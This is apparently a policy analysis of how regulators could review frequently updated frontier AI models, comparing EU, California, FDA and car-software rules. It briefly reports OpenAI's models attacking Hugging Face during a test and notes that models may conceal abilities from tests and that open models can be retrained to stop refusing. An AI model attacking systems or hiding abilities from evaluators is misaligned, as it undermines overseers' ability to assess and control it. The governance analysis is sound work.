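The average gap was 53 days, so the team would barely keep up. GPT-5.4 would wait 17 days for the team to finish its predecessor, and GPT-5.5 would wait 13. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol from its limited preview on 26 June would change two of the gaps but not the average. The bigger problem is that decisions would soon go out of date, because on average the next model would be ready about 8 days after the reviewers had approved the last one.

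These dates hold only if every submission passes the first time. In the invented example, missing information in the file delayed the deadline by 49 days, nearly the average time between OpenAI's releases.

Some of the review can happen before the developer finishes the model. Staff can agree on the tests during training, read about the safeguards early and examine preliminary versions. If they did 30 of the 45 days' work in advance, the release would wait only 15 days. Outside testers already work before release. METR, for instance, had 10 business days of access to Mythos 5.1, although it ran only a few tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. But early tests are run on an earlier version, so staff would need to repeat the most important ones on the final version.

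Other releases would add to the load. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, according to the release list on its website. GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, and The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the next versions of Astra and Sol came out on 17 November. Counting Astra, that makes six release dates in 75 days, or one every 15 days on average. A reviewer that examined every model would have about three reviews open at once. Some of these models are cheaper and may not need a full review, but a low price doesn't show that a model is harmless, since OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence".

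Updates without a new name would add to this. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year, roughly one every ten weeks. If five companies each released a model every 53 days, a submission would arrive about every 11 days, and the reviewer would have four or five open at once. A larger staff could manage that, but a decision about one version still wouldn't apply to the next.

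Faster review would not prevent harm that happens before release either. For example, a release gateway would not have stopped OpenAI's models from attacking Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

### Where a single submission still works

A single submission still suits a model whose version and configuration stay fixed. A hospital, for example, might run one version on its own servers for a year without changing its tools or instructions. A reviewer could identify every part of that system, test it and reach a conclusion that would remain true until someone changed the system. New attacks might weaken the safeguards, and new tests might reveal abilities nobody had looked for, but the submission would still describe the system in use.

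Even for a product that changes often, reviewers need a full first examination to compare later versions with. Tests run with safeguards off and the strongest available harness would be worth the most effort, because their results still hold when safeguards or access change.

Review before release matters more for models with open weights, because it may be the last chance to prevent harm from them. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update within about a day because the model ran on the company's own servers. A commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute observed that a developer can't roll back an open model that way.

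A published file of weights also suits this kind of review well, because it doesn't change. Outsiders can check that they have exactly the version in the submission and repeat the tests years later. But other people can build new models from it. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, the company made that coding model by further training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A submission for Kimi K2.5 would remain accurate for the original file, but it couldn't describe Composer or any other model later made from it. Reviewers would have to judge, before the weights were published, how dangerous such models could become.

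## Which updates should trigger a new review?

A reviewer would soon fall behind if it examined every change to a model, but its file on the model would go out of date if it examined none. It therefore needs triggers, which are rules that decide which updates must go back for review. Most triggers compare the new version with either the version just before it or the reference version, meaning the last version that received a full substantive review. The choice between the two matters a great deal.

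The EU and California already have triggers for frontier models. Neither requires approval before release, so the triggers determine when a developer repeats its own assessment or publishes a new document, and no official has to approve the update.

### When a Model Report needs an update

A company that has signed the EU Code of Practice must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its argument that the model's risks are acceptable. The Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, gives five examples of such grounds:

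- one of the conditions under which the company said its argument would fail has come true;
- the model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially or will do so, for example through further post-training, new tools or more computing time per answer;
- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
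- new developments cast doubt on the old tests or make much better ones available.

The last two can apply even to a model that hasn't changed. For instance, a new test like the one OpenAI built after the attack on Hugging Face could be a reason to reopen the report on a model already on sale.

Under the first ground, the company writes some of its own triggers. If it states in its report that the argument fails once more than 1% of harmful requests get a useful answer, anyone with the data can tell when that has happened. A report that mentions only "significant changes in circumstances" is much less useful. An evidence screen could check whether a report gives a measurable threshold without judging whether 1% is the right figure.

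If the company changes the model deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it internally, or up to 15 business days later than that if it qualifies for the extension that also applies to first reports. Customers could therefore be using a major change before the AI Office has read about it. If something else triggers the update, such as an incident, the company must finish updating the report within "a reasonable amount of time".

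The Code sets no numerical threshold for "materially", and the company makes the first judgment. If it decides that an update is immaterial, it files nothing, and the AI Office may never learn about the decision. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to hold more. Staff could ask about borderline updates in those discussions, but outsiders wouldn't see the answers.

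A time limit partly makes up for this. A company must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. If the developer in the invented example had sent a report on 17 May 2027, the next would be due by 17 November.

The company can skip the update in three cases. It can do so if the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the company has identified. The second exception avoids a pointless report on a model that will soon be surpassed. But the older model may stay on sale, and once it is no longer among the company's most capable, the six-month rule stops applying to it, leaving only the judgment about material changes.

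Between full assessments, companies also run quicker tests at "trigger points", which they choose and justify in their safety frameworks. The Code suggests basing these points on elapsed time, training compute or the number of users, among other things. Poor results can lead to a full assessment.

### A lighter track for similar models

The "similarly safe or safer" category lets a company do less work on a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. A model qualifies for a given risk if it meets three conditions. First, the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur. Second, the model scores no higher than the older model on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, within a negligible margin of error. Third, the company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

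A model that qualifies doesn't need an independent outside evaluator, as Kodama and Chen (2026) also point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies. The company doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report or give outside researchers free access to the model after release.

These exemptions are attractive to a company that releases models often. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations in a full assessment, which is longer than the average gap between OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026.

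The older model, which the Code calls a "safe reference model", must have gone through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. Neither requirement applies to models that were on the market before the Commission published this part of the Code in July 2025. A model that skipped parts of the assessment because it resembled another one presumably can't be a reference model, since the Code treats those parts as unfinished. On that reading, a company can't use model A to skip parts of model B's assessment, then use B to do the same for C.

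However, the Code does not spell this out. It allows companies to disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially raise the risk. If a similar model could become the next reference, small increases might add up even though each one is disregarded.

### When does an update make a new model?

It's hard to define a new model when developers constantly retrain, shrink and combine the ones they have. This would make it hard to apply a simpler trigger, which is to review every new model but not changes to old ones.

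The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's life from its large first training run and treat anything the original developer does to it afterward, even after release, as part of the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with their earlier draft, confirms that such later work never creates a new model.

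Product names therefore don't show whether a model is legally new. Two products with different names and very different abilities can legally be one model if they come from the same first training run. A model from a fresh run is new even if it is weaker. The developer must still keep its documents up to date and assess the risks throughout the model's life, but a major retraining falls under the rules on updates, where the outcome depends on whether the change is material.

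Different rules apply if another company modifies the model. The European Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

If the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, another company would become a provider by using more than a third of that, or 2 × 10^25 operations, to modify it. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that used 10^25 operations would therefore become a provider only if it couldn't find or estimate the original figure.

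The Commission chose a relative test because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more computing than training a small model on the same data. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently be big enough to meet the test, which it describes as mainly "forward-looking". A company whose modification of a model with systemic risk meets the test must notify the Commission and fulfil the duties for such models.

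Computing power is a poor measure of some of the most dangerous changes. Retraining an open model to stop refusing harmful requests may take only a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it originally. Under the guidelines, the European Commission could still decide that whoever retrained it had significantly changed the model's risk, because the one-third threshold is only an indication and each case needs its own assessment. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the threshold as firmer, stating that companies become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third, and that most fine-tuning will not.

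The test also seems to miss the combined effect of changes made by several companies in turn. If five companies each added 20% of the computing used for the original model, the total would double, but under a literal reading of the test, none of them would have crossed the threshold.

The EU has another trigger, "substantial modification", for AI systems in uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk. This trigger belongs to a separate set of rules and doesn't determine when a Model Report needs an update. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the AI Office was still preparing guidance on substantial modification in June 2026.

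### California leaves the definition to developers

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define the phrase, but it requires a large developer to describe in its own published framework how it decides when a model has been modified enough to need a report.

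That description has legal force because, as Kodama and Chen note, the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A developer that promised a report after any retraining would have to produce one. But a vague promise is hard to break, and the developer can change its framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's consent.

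The law also has a gap for smaller developers. Every frontier developer must publish a report for a substantially modified model, but only large developers must have a framework. A smaller developer therefore has to report without a definition of "substantially modified" from either the legislature or itself.

SB 53's computing-power threshold for frontier models handles accumulated change better than the EU's test for modifiers. The threshold is 10^26 operations, including those used in the first training run and in any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A developer that builds on an existing model can therefore cross the threshold through a series of updates, even if none is large enough alone.

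### Triggers in company frameworks

The EU and California both rely on companies' own frameworks, so the contents of those frameworks matter. The first generation set numerical triggers for new tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new tests whenever a model's "effective compute" more than doubled. This measure counts better training methods as well as raw computing power. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

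Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Both thresholds counted from the last model assessed this way, so a series of small updates would eventually trigger a new assessment.

Later versions leave more to judgment. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every new frontier model the company plans to release. It covers an incremental update only if the model's abilities increase unexpectedly and significantly, and a change in how the company offers a model only if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. In its February 2025 version, Google DeepMind promised to test its most powerful models regularly, without the earlier multiples. It also set alert thresholds below the dangerous level to leave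 a margin until the next round of tests. Anthropic replaced its 2024 policy in February 2026.

Dropping the compute multiples was reasonable, because developers now get much of their progress from methods that use little training compute. But OpenAI's rule for incremental updates is partly circular, because the company can only find out that abilities have risen unexpectedly by testing for them. This kind of trigger works only if the developer runs at least a quick test on every update.

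### How drug makers report changes

The rules so far mostly use a yes-or-no test of whether an update is material. American drug regulation instead grades changes by how likely they are to harm a drug's quality, strength or purity in ways that could affect its safety or effectiveness. Under 21 CFR 314.70, a manufacturer that changes an approved drug or how it makes the drug must first assess the effects, then tell the FDA in one of three ways, depending on the grade.

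A drug manufacturer must get the FDA's approval before distributing a drug with a change that has substantial potential for harm, such as a new formula. For a moderate change, such as a new type of container that does not affect the drug's quality, it must notify the FDA at least 30 days in advance. It can report a minor change, such as removing an ingredient that affects only the drug's color, in its annual report.

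The 30-day route includes a completeness screen. If the FDA tells the manufacturer within the 30 days that required information is missing, the manufacturer can't distribute the altered drug until it supplies that information. The FDA can also reply that the change needs approval first, so the manufacturer's choice of route isn't final. A few changes, including stronger warnings on the label, can take effect as soon as the FDA receives the notice, because making patients wait for them would defeat their purpose.

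Applied to the invented developer, a similar scheme might look like this. The sorting is an inference.

| Update | Route |
|---|---|
| Retrained weights, looser safeguards, or publication of the weights | Approval first |
| A new tool, a better harness, or a larger group of vetted customers | Notice 30 days before release |
| Stricter safeguards, or a return to a version already reviewed | Notice on the day of release |
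| A correction to system instructions that leaves their meaning unchanged | Annual report |

The third row would have mattered for GPT-4o in April 2025. If OpenAI had had to wait for approval before restoring the earlier version, users would have had the overly agreeable one for longer.

The scheme fits AI less well than medicines. The FDA has long experience of which manufacturing changes matter, but nobody can reliably predict how a new tool will change a model's abilities. Adding a web browser might warrant prior approval for one model and only a notice for another. The first row is also too broad for a product like Cursor's coding model, which the company can retrain too often for a reviewer to approve each version. A scheme that sorts updates by type therefore also needs some measurement of their effects.

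### Small increases that add up

Comparing each update only with the previous version creates a different problem, because small changes can add up to a large one without triggering a review. Suppose a developer scores its model's hacking ability from 0 to 100, and an update needs a new review only if it raises the score by at least 5 points. If the reviewed version scores 30 and each of the next ten updates adds 4 points, the model will reach 70 without another review.

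This can happen even if the developer didn't plan it, because ten modest improvements made in good faith have the same effect as one large improvement split up to avoid the rule.

If the rule instead compares each update with the reference version, the first update is 4 points above it and is not reviewed. The second is 8 points above it and goes to review. If the reviewer accepts the second update, it becomes the new reference version, and the fourth update triggers the next review. Over ten updates, the reviewer examines five. At 45 days each, those reviews take one team 225 days, half the time needed to review all ten.

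Comparing an update with the reference version also works better when tests are imprecise. If a test is accurate only to within 3 points, a measured rise of 4 could be a true rise of anywhere from 1 to 7, but a true gap of 20 points from the reference version would be obvious. The developer has to keep the reference version and its harness, because scores from an old test are hard to compare with scores from a new one. When a better test becomes available, the developer should run it on both versions.

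This trigger ensures that someone looks at the model after every few updates, but each reviewer may accept a further 8 points, and after five reviews the score would still be 70. A fixed ceiling would help. For example, the reviewer could decide in advance that any score above 50 requires the strongest safeguards, however gradually the score rose.

### Rare mistakes, repeated

Change can also accumulate by chance. Suppose a developer must test each update before release, and the test wrongly passes an unacceptable update 5% of the time. That may be tolerable for a single update. But if the developer submits 12 unacceptable updates and the test's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%.

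Most developers won't produce 12 unacceptable updates in a row. If only three of the 12 were unacceptable, the chance of at least one of them passing would be about 14%. The test's mistakes also may not be independent. If it can't detect a certain kind of bad update, that kind could pass every time.

One answer is to make each test stricter. To keep the chance of passing at least one of 12 unacceptable updates at 5%, each could have only about a 0.43% chance of passing. With an ordinary statistical test, the developer would then need roughly twice as much test data to keep the same 80% chance of passing a good update. Without the extra data, the stricter test would hold back more good updates.

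Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem for medical software that learns from new data, in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2021). They borrowed the term "bio-creep" from drug trials, where a new drug sometimes has to show only that it isn't much worse than the existing treatment. If each new drug is slightly worse than the last and then becomes the standard for the next, treatment can gradually deteriorate even though every drug passes its trial.

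One study treated the approval of software updates as a long series of statistical tests. In its simulations, a developer kept proposing modifications, and an automatic policy decided whether to approve each one. The study compared simple policies, which did not guarantee a limit on mistakes over the whole series, with two that did. One of these limited the expected number of bad approvals. The other limited bad approvals as a share of all approvals, and how often a bad version became the benchmark for later ones.

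The two policies combined three methods to achieve this. They gave the series an error budget that each test drew on and successful tests could partly refill. They could check results as data arrived instead of waiting for a fixed sample. They also made the comparisons in a set order, and a modification had to pass each one before moving to the next.

In the simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under the simple policies, but the two policies with guarantees controlled it without greatly reducing the number of beneficial modifications approved. At least under those conditions, a regulator doesn't have to choose between freezing a product and letting it slowly get worse.

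Those conditions are easier than the ones a reviewer of frontier models would face. The guarantees assume that the patients and the source of data stay the same, and that the developer can eventually check each prediction against the truth. Users of a frontier model keep finding new uses and new ways around its safeguards, and reviewers have no steady supply of confirmed answers on whether it could help with a biological weapon. The study is good evidence that separate approvals that each look reasonable can add up to a bad result, but it doesn't show what error budget would keep a frontier model safe.

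### Choosing a trigger

A reviewer could base its trigger on computing power, measured ability, the type of change or elapsed time. Each of these triggers misses some updates, and developers can avoid some triggers more easily than others.

| Trigger | What it misses | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute used for the update | New tools, better harnesses, looser safeguards, cheap retraining | Use more efficient training, or let the model compute longer per answer |
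| Rise in a measured ability | Risks with no test, weaker safeguards, abilities the model conceals | Test with a weak harness, or train the model on similar questions |
| Type of change | Routine-looking changes with large effects, and changes that do harm only in combination | Describe a major change as a minor one |
| Time since the last review | Dangerous updates between two dates | Release a risky update just after a review |

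Training compute is the weakest of the four triggers for reviewing updates, although it is useful for deciding which developers a law should cover. Changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without any training, so a trigger based on training compute would have missed that change.

Measured ability is much closer to what the reviewer cares about. But it doesn't cover risks that the developer doesn't test for, and GPT-4o's faulty update had done well in most of OpenAI's tests. The type of change is a useful supplement because the developer knows it before running any tests. A rule requiring review of every new training signal would have flagged the GPT-4o update, whatever its scores, though it is less certain that the reviewers would have spotted the fault.

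Developers have an incentive to describe changes as minor. Staff can limit this by asking for a complete record of changes, checking a few at random, and penalizing false descriptions. Elapsed time is the hardest trigger to avoid, since it doesn't depend on anyone's description or test, but it is also the slowest. OpenAI went from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra within six months.

A sensible rule would combine the last three. The type of change would decide the route, and the developer would run a short set of tests on every update, using the strongest harness available. If the score exceeded the reference version's by more than a set margin, or passed the fixed ceiling, the update would go to full review whatever its type. Every model still on sale would return for review after six months if anything about it had changed.

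For Cursor's five-hour cycle, even this would be too slow if staff had to read each result. Software would have to run the short tests and block any version that exceeded the margin, following a plan the reviewer had approved in advance.

The margin should depend on how close the model is to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 50, a rise of 5 points matters little for a model that scores 10 and a great deal for one that scores 46. A reviewer could start with a narrow margin and widen it if the quick tests prove good at predicting the results of full reviews. If the reviewer started with a margin that was too wide, the updates it missed would already be in use by the time the mistake was found.

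## What can replace or supplement a single submission?

A reviewer who can't read every update could approve some changes in advance, approve the developer's process for making changes, examine the developer periodically, or monitor the model after release. Regulators and companies have tried versions of all four, though much of the experience comes from medical devices and cars.

### Approving changes in advance

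A predetermined change control plan lists changes that a developer may make later without a new submission, along with the tests each one must pass. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, so a company gets permission for its product and for a set of future versions at the same time. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan for a device that uses AI should have three parts:

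- The Description of Modifications lists each planned change and the performance the company expects from it. It also covers how often updates will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether all devices will get the same change or some will adapt to a particular hospital or patient.
- The Modification Protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it. The company fixes the pass marks in advance.
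- The Impact Assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests in the protocol will control the risks.

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and its summary of the current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes the same three parts.

One of the 2024 edition's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient's condition is becoming unstable. The company's plan allows it to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of real emergencies it detects stays within a set margin of the original's. Suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points (the guidance leaves the numbers blank). A retrained version gives far fewer false alarms and detects 89%, with enough test data to rule out a fall of more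 than 2 points. The company can release it after updating the label, telling users and recording the change.

In the guidance's second scenario, retraining leaves both figures unchanged, but the company notices that the software can now predict instability before it begins. The company wants to advertise this. The plan doesn't specify how to test predictions, and a wrong one could harm a patient, so the company needs a new submission.

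The margin in this example is measured from the original device, so a series of small losses can't add up to a large one. Similarly, under American law, a company that wants to show its 510(k) device is equivalent to one with a plan must compare it with the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version in a new submission.

If a company departs from its plan, the FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and could seek to seize it or get a court order. But a disagreement over the plan need not delay the product. If the company can't fix the plan's problems during the review, it can withdraw the plan, and the FDA may authorize the device without it.

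A plan for the invented developer might allow monthly retraining to improve the code the model writes, provided that its hacking score stays within 3 points of the reference version's. An update that improves the code and raises the hacking score by 1 point would be allowed. If the next update also meets every condition in the plan, but an expert testing it finds that it can now design laboratory work with viruses, it should still go to full review.

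If a device company doesn't advertise a new ability, hospitals may never rely on it, but customers of a general-purpose model can use an ability whether or not the developer mentions it. A plan for frontier models would therefore have to require someone to look for significant new abilities, and require another review of a version as soon as anyone found one. Experts can't explore a model properly every five hours, so a product updated as often as Cursor's would need a limit on how far it could change between examinations.

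The FDA also recommends that a plan contain only a few specific changes that the company can verify, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use. This works for software that reads one kind of signal for one purpose. But developers who retrain a frontier model usually hope it will improve at many things, including some they have not thought of. For frontier models, plans would probably work best for narrow changes, such as improving one skill, supporting new hardware or adjusting a filter.

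### The European exemption for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a company to repeat its conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements, whenever someone substantially modifies the system. But if a system continues to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial modifications when the company determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the original conformity assessment must have covered those changes.

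The exemption seems to cover a system that sorts job applications and adjusts its weights weekly within limits set out in the original file. If the system also began to estimate applicants' emotional stability, the company could not plausibly claim to have planned that change.

The exemption gives less protection than the FDA's procedure because regulators often never see the plan. For most high-risk uses on the Act's list, including employment and education, companies carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so a company could approve its own list of future changes. The exemption also covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models as such, so it doesn't excuse the developer of a frontier model from updating its Model Report.

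There has been little chance to learn from it. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The package also amended Article 43, and the Commission warns that its online text doesn't yet include those amendments.

### Approving the way a car maker updates its software

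Car makers send software updates to vehicles that authorities have already approved. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, therefore has the authority assess the manufacturer's update process as well as the vehicle. Under the original version (UN, 2021), a manufacturer needs a certificate for its "software update management system" before it can get approval for a vehicle type that accepts updates.

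To get the certificate, the manufacturer must show that it can identify every version of the relevant software, work out which other systems an update might affect, and decide whether the update changes anything the authority approved. It must consider whether existing test results will "no longer cover the vehicle after modification". It then keeps a record of each update, including its purpose, the systems it may affect, the configuration before and after, and whether the manufacturer asked for approval.

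If a vehicle manufacturer redesigns the music player's menu, it records that the update affects no approved system and releases it. If it changes the braking software in a way that alters a value used in the original approval, it has to go back to the authority, which can accept that the vehicle still complies or demand a new test report.

The certificate lasts up to three years. The authority can check the manufacturer at any time, withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements, and decide whether a change to the update process calls for new checks. If the certificate expires, existing vehicle approvals stay valid. If a wireless update fails to install, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or to a safe state. Later amendments may require manufacturers to change their update systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025).

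The UN regulation therefore supplements product approval. The authority approves the vehicle first, and a certified process then determines which later updates need the authority's attention. A reviewer of AI models could copy much of this, especially the record-keeping. Sorting the updates would be harder, because vehicle rules define measurable properties of brakes and steering, and an engineer can often tell which of them a line of code affects, but nobody can reliably tell from a change in a model's weights which abilities it will alter.

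The developer would make the first judgment about each update, as under the EU Code, but the authority could later use the records to find mistaken judgments.

### The FDA's attempt to certify software companies

In July 2017, the FDA began to explore whether it could review a company's software products more quickly if the company had an excellent record of developing and maintaining software. It tested this idea with nine companies in the Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert. The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes a process in which staff would appraise the company, carry out a streamlined review of each product, and then monitor how the product performed in use.

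Staff talked to companies' engineers, security experts and customer service teams, on site or remotely. They collected 250 possible performance measures and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version). They learned more from these measures than from reading the companies' written procedures, which is a reason not to judge AI developers mainly by their published frameworks.

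The FDA also tried using the appraisals in product reviews by taking past submissions and replacing some of the usual software documents with a summary of the appraisal. Either a short statement that the company was precertified or a detailed report could work, but anything in between raised more questions than it answered, particularly for reviewers who hadn't taken part in the appraisal. The early appraisals also had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support a regulatory decision.

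Existing law then limited the pilot. The FDA had restricted its formal tests to De Novo requests, the route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and few of the nine companies' products were suitable. When the agency authorizes a device by this route, it also sets requirements for later devices of the same kind, so any special conditions for a pilot company would have applied to competitors outside the pilot. The FDA also couldn't make participants supply more information than the law already required. It concluded in September 2022 that the approach was not practical under its current powers and that Congress would have to change the law.

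Even with a new law, precertification would not have replaced product reviews. The FDA found that appraising the company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that those reviews were particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk ones. It wasn't yet ready to identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal would be enough. Frontier models are novel and potentially high-risk, so the pilot is evidence against letting a trusted developer skip tests of its models, though only modest evidence because the FDA tested few devices and the companies had volunteered.

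### Reviewing the developer at intervals

A reviewer can also examine a developer on a fixed schedule, whether or not a release is planned. Anthropic does a version of this to itself through its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026 and which relies partly on periodic Risk Reports covering its deployed models. Periodic reports can catch gradual changes that no single release made obvious. But Anthropic writes the reports itself, and the same rewrite dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, so an alarming report would not automatically trigger a pause.

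In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made a general case for regulating developers. They proposed that a law apply to a company because of its own characteristics, such as very large spending on AI research, rather than because one of its models crossed a computing threshold. Many risks depend on the company's conduct, including how well it protects its weights and how it uses unreleased models internally, and a submission about one model might mention neither.

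Illinois has made outside safety audits compulsory through SB 315. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) singles out Illinois for requiring these audits on top of the transparency plans and incident reports that other recent state laws require. The value of an audit depends heavily on its scope. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework would have to pass a developer that carefully followed a bad one. An auditor who can examine test records, interview staff and rerun experiments could discover that the framework itself was inadequate.

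At the federal level, audits are still voluntary. The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is a single page long. It commits them to:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems;
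- an independent external auditor who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate properly;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

On 3 December, officials met the companies and set dates, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and its board committee will "aim" to have held a meeting to review compliance.

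The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, which might be useful if they help find weaknesses in the drafts. But none of these dates is a deadline for a first audit report, and the external auditor's job is to check that controls operate, not to decide whether a model is safe to release. The companies also plan to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring thinks this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The Frontier Act before Congress contains some of the same ideas, including strong internal risk management and independent evaluation.

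### Can a sound developer release a dangerous model?

The main objection to relying on reviews of developers is that a company with experienced staff, a good safety record and regular audits can still misjudge a new model, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. An auditor who had visited a month earlier might not have noticed that OpenAI had no test for agreeableness. The FDA's conclusion about novel devices supports this objection.

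Supporters of developer-level review can reply that model review also has gaps. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, when there was no release for a gateway to examine. Reviewers of the developer could have asked how it isolated its tests, who watched them and how quickly staff could stop them. An auditor can also look at many decisions together. Managers may be reasonable to overrule their expert testers once, but doing so five times in a year would suggest that the testers have no real influence.

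The objection rules out replacing model tests with developer reviews, but the reply gives good reason to use both. After Pre-Cert, the FDA suggested a similar combination, in which a future system could appraise every company thoroughly and use the results to shorten product reviews, which would then focus on what an appraisal can't reveal. A reviewer of AI models could likewise examine a developer's security, test procedures and incident handling once a year, and limit each model's submission to evidence about that model.

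### Watching the model after release

Some problems are too rare to find in advance. Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer to 1 request in 10,000. A test with 1,000 requests has about a 10% chance of producing at least one such answer. If customers send a million requests a day, the model will give about 100 such answers a day. A filter that detects only a fifth of them would still flag about 20 a day.

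The EU Code of Practice requires companies to monitor their models after release, partly to find out whether the Model Report needs an update. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, running anonymous reporting channels, paying people who find flaws, and searching public forums for signs of misuse.

On 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed this duty, in Measure 3.5 of the Code, with a taskforce of companies that have signed the Code. According to the German publication Digital Magazin (2026), the Office explained that analysis of how people actually use a model can form part of the monitoring and inform the assessment of systemic risk. Digital Magazin concludes that companies must now observe real use, but this may go further than the Office intended, since "can" is weaker than "must".

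The taskforce also discussed "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company justify releasing a riskier model by arguing that competitors already offer comparably unsafe ones. The AI Office said it would accept this only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. A company that relied on such a clause would have to monitor its competitors, because the justification could fail if they improved their safeguards. The Office has not decided how to judge whether another company's model is as unsafe.

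Monitoring shows the developer a harm only after someone has attempted or suffered it, and even one successful attack with a biological weapon would be unacceptable. The developer also holds most of the data and may be reluctant to share bad news. If the weights are open, the developer can't see most uses of the model, because people run it on their own computers.

### Safety cases that can expire

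A developer that monitors its model also needs a rule for acting on the results. One way is to break the safety case into separate claims and give each one a measurable condition. If a condition fails, the developer can no longer rely on the safety case's conclusion until it has repaired that part of the argument.

For the invented developer, which may offer its model only to vetted customers, the case might look like this:

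| Claim | Condition to watch | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows who uses the model | Staff have checked the identity of every customer in the past year | Suspend unchecked accounts |
| Safeguards stop most dangerous requests | Monthly attack tests succeed less than 1% of the time | Restore the last safeguards that met the limit, and investigate |
| Staff can review suspicious use | They examine every serious alert within 24 hours | Stop admitting customers until they catch up |
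| The model's abilities are as described | No new test or incident shows a significant unlisted ability | Return to full review |

These conditions and limits are invented, but they show how a safety case could account for changes that leave the model untouched. If the number of customers grew tenfold, the third condition might fail even though every test score was still correct. The EU Code already calls for companies to state when their argument would no longer hold.

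A safety case of this kind reopens only when a condition that someone thought to include fails. The last row is meant to catch surprises, but it depends on somebody noticing them. The developer could also set conditions that are unlikely to fail, so the substantive reviewers would have to judge whether they are strict enough.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers often get only a short time with a model before its release. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embed third-party evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

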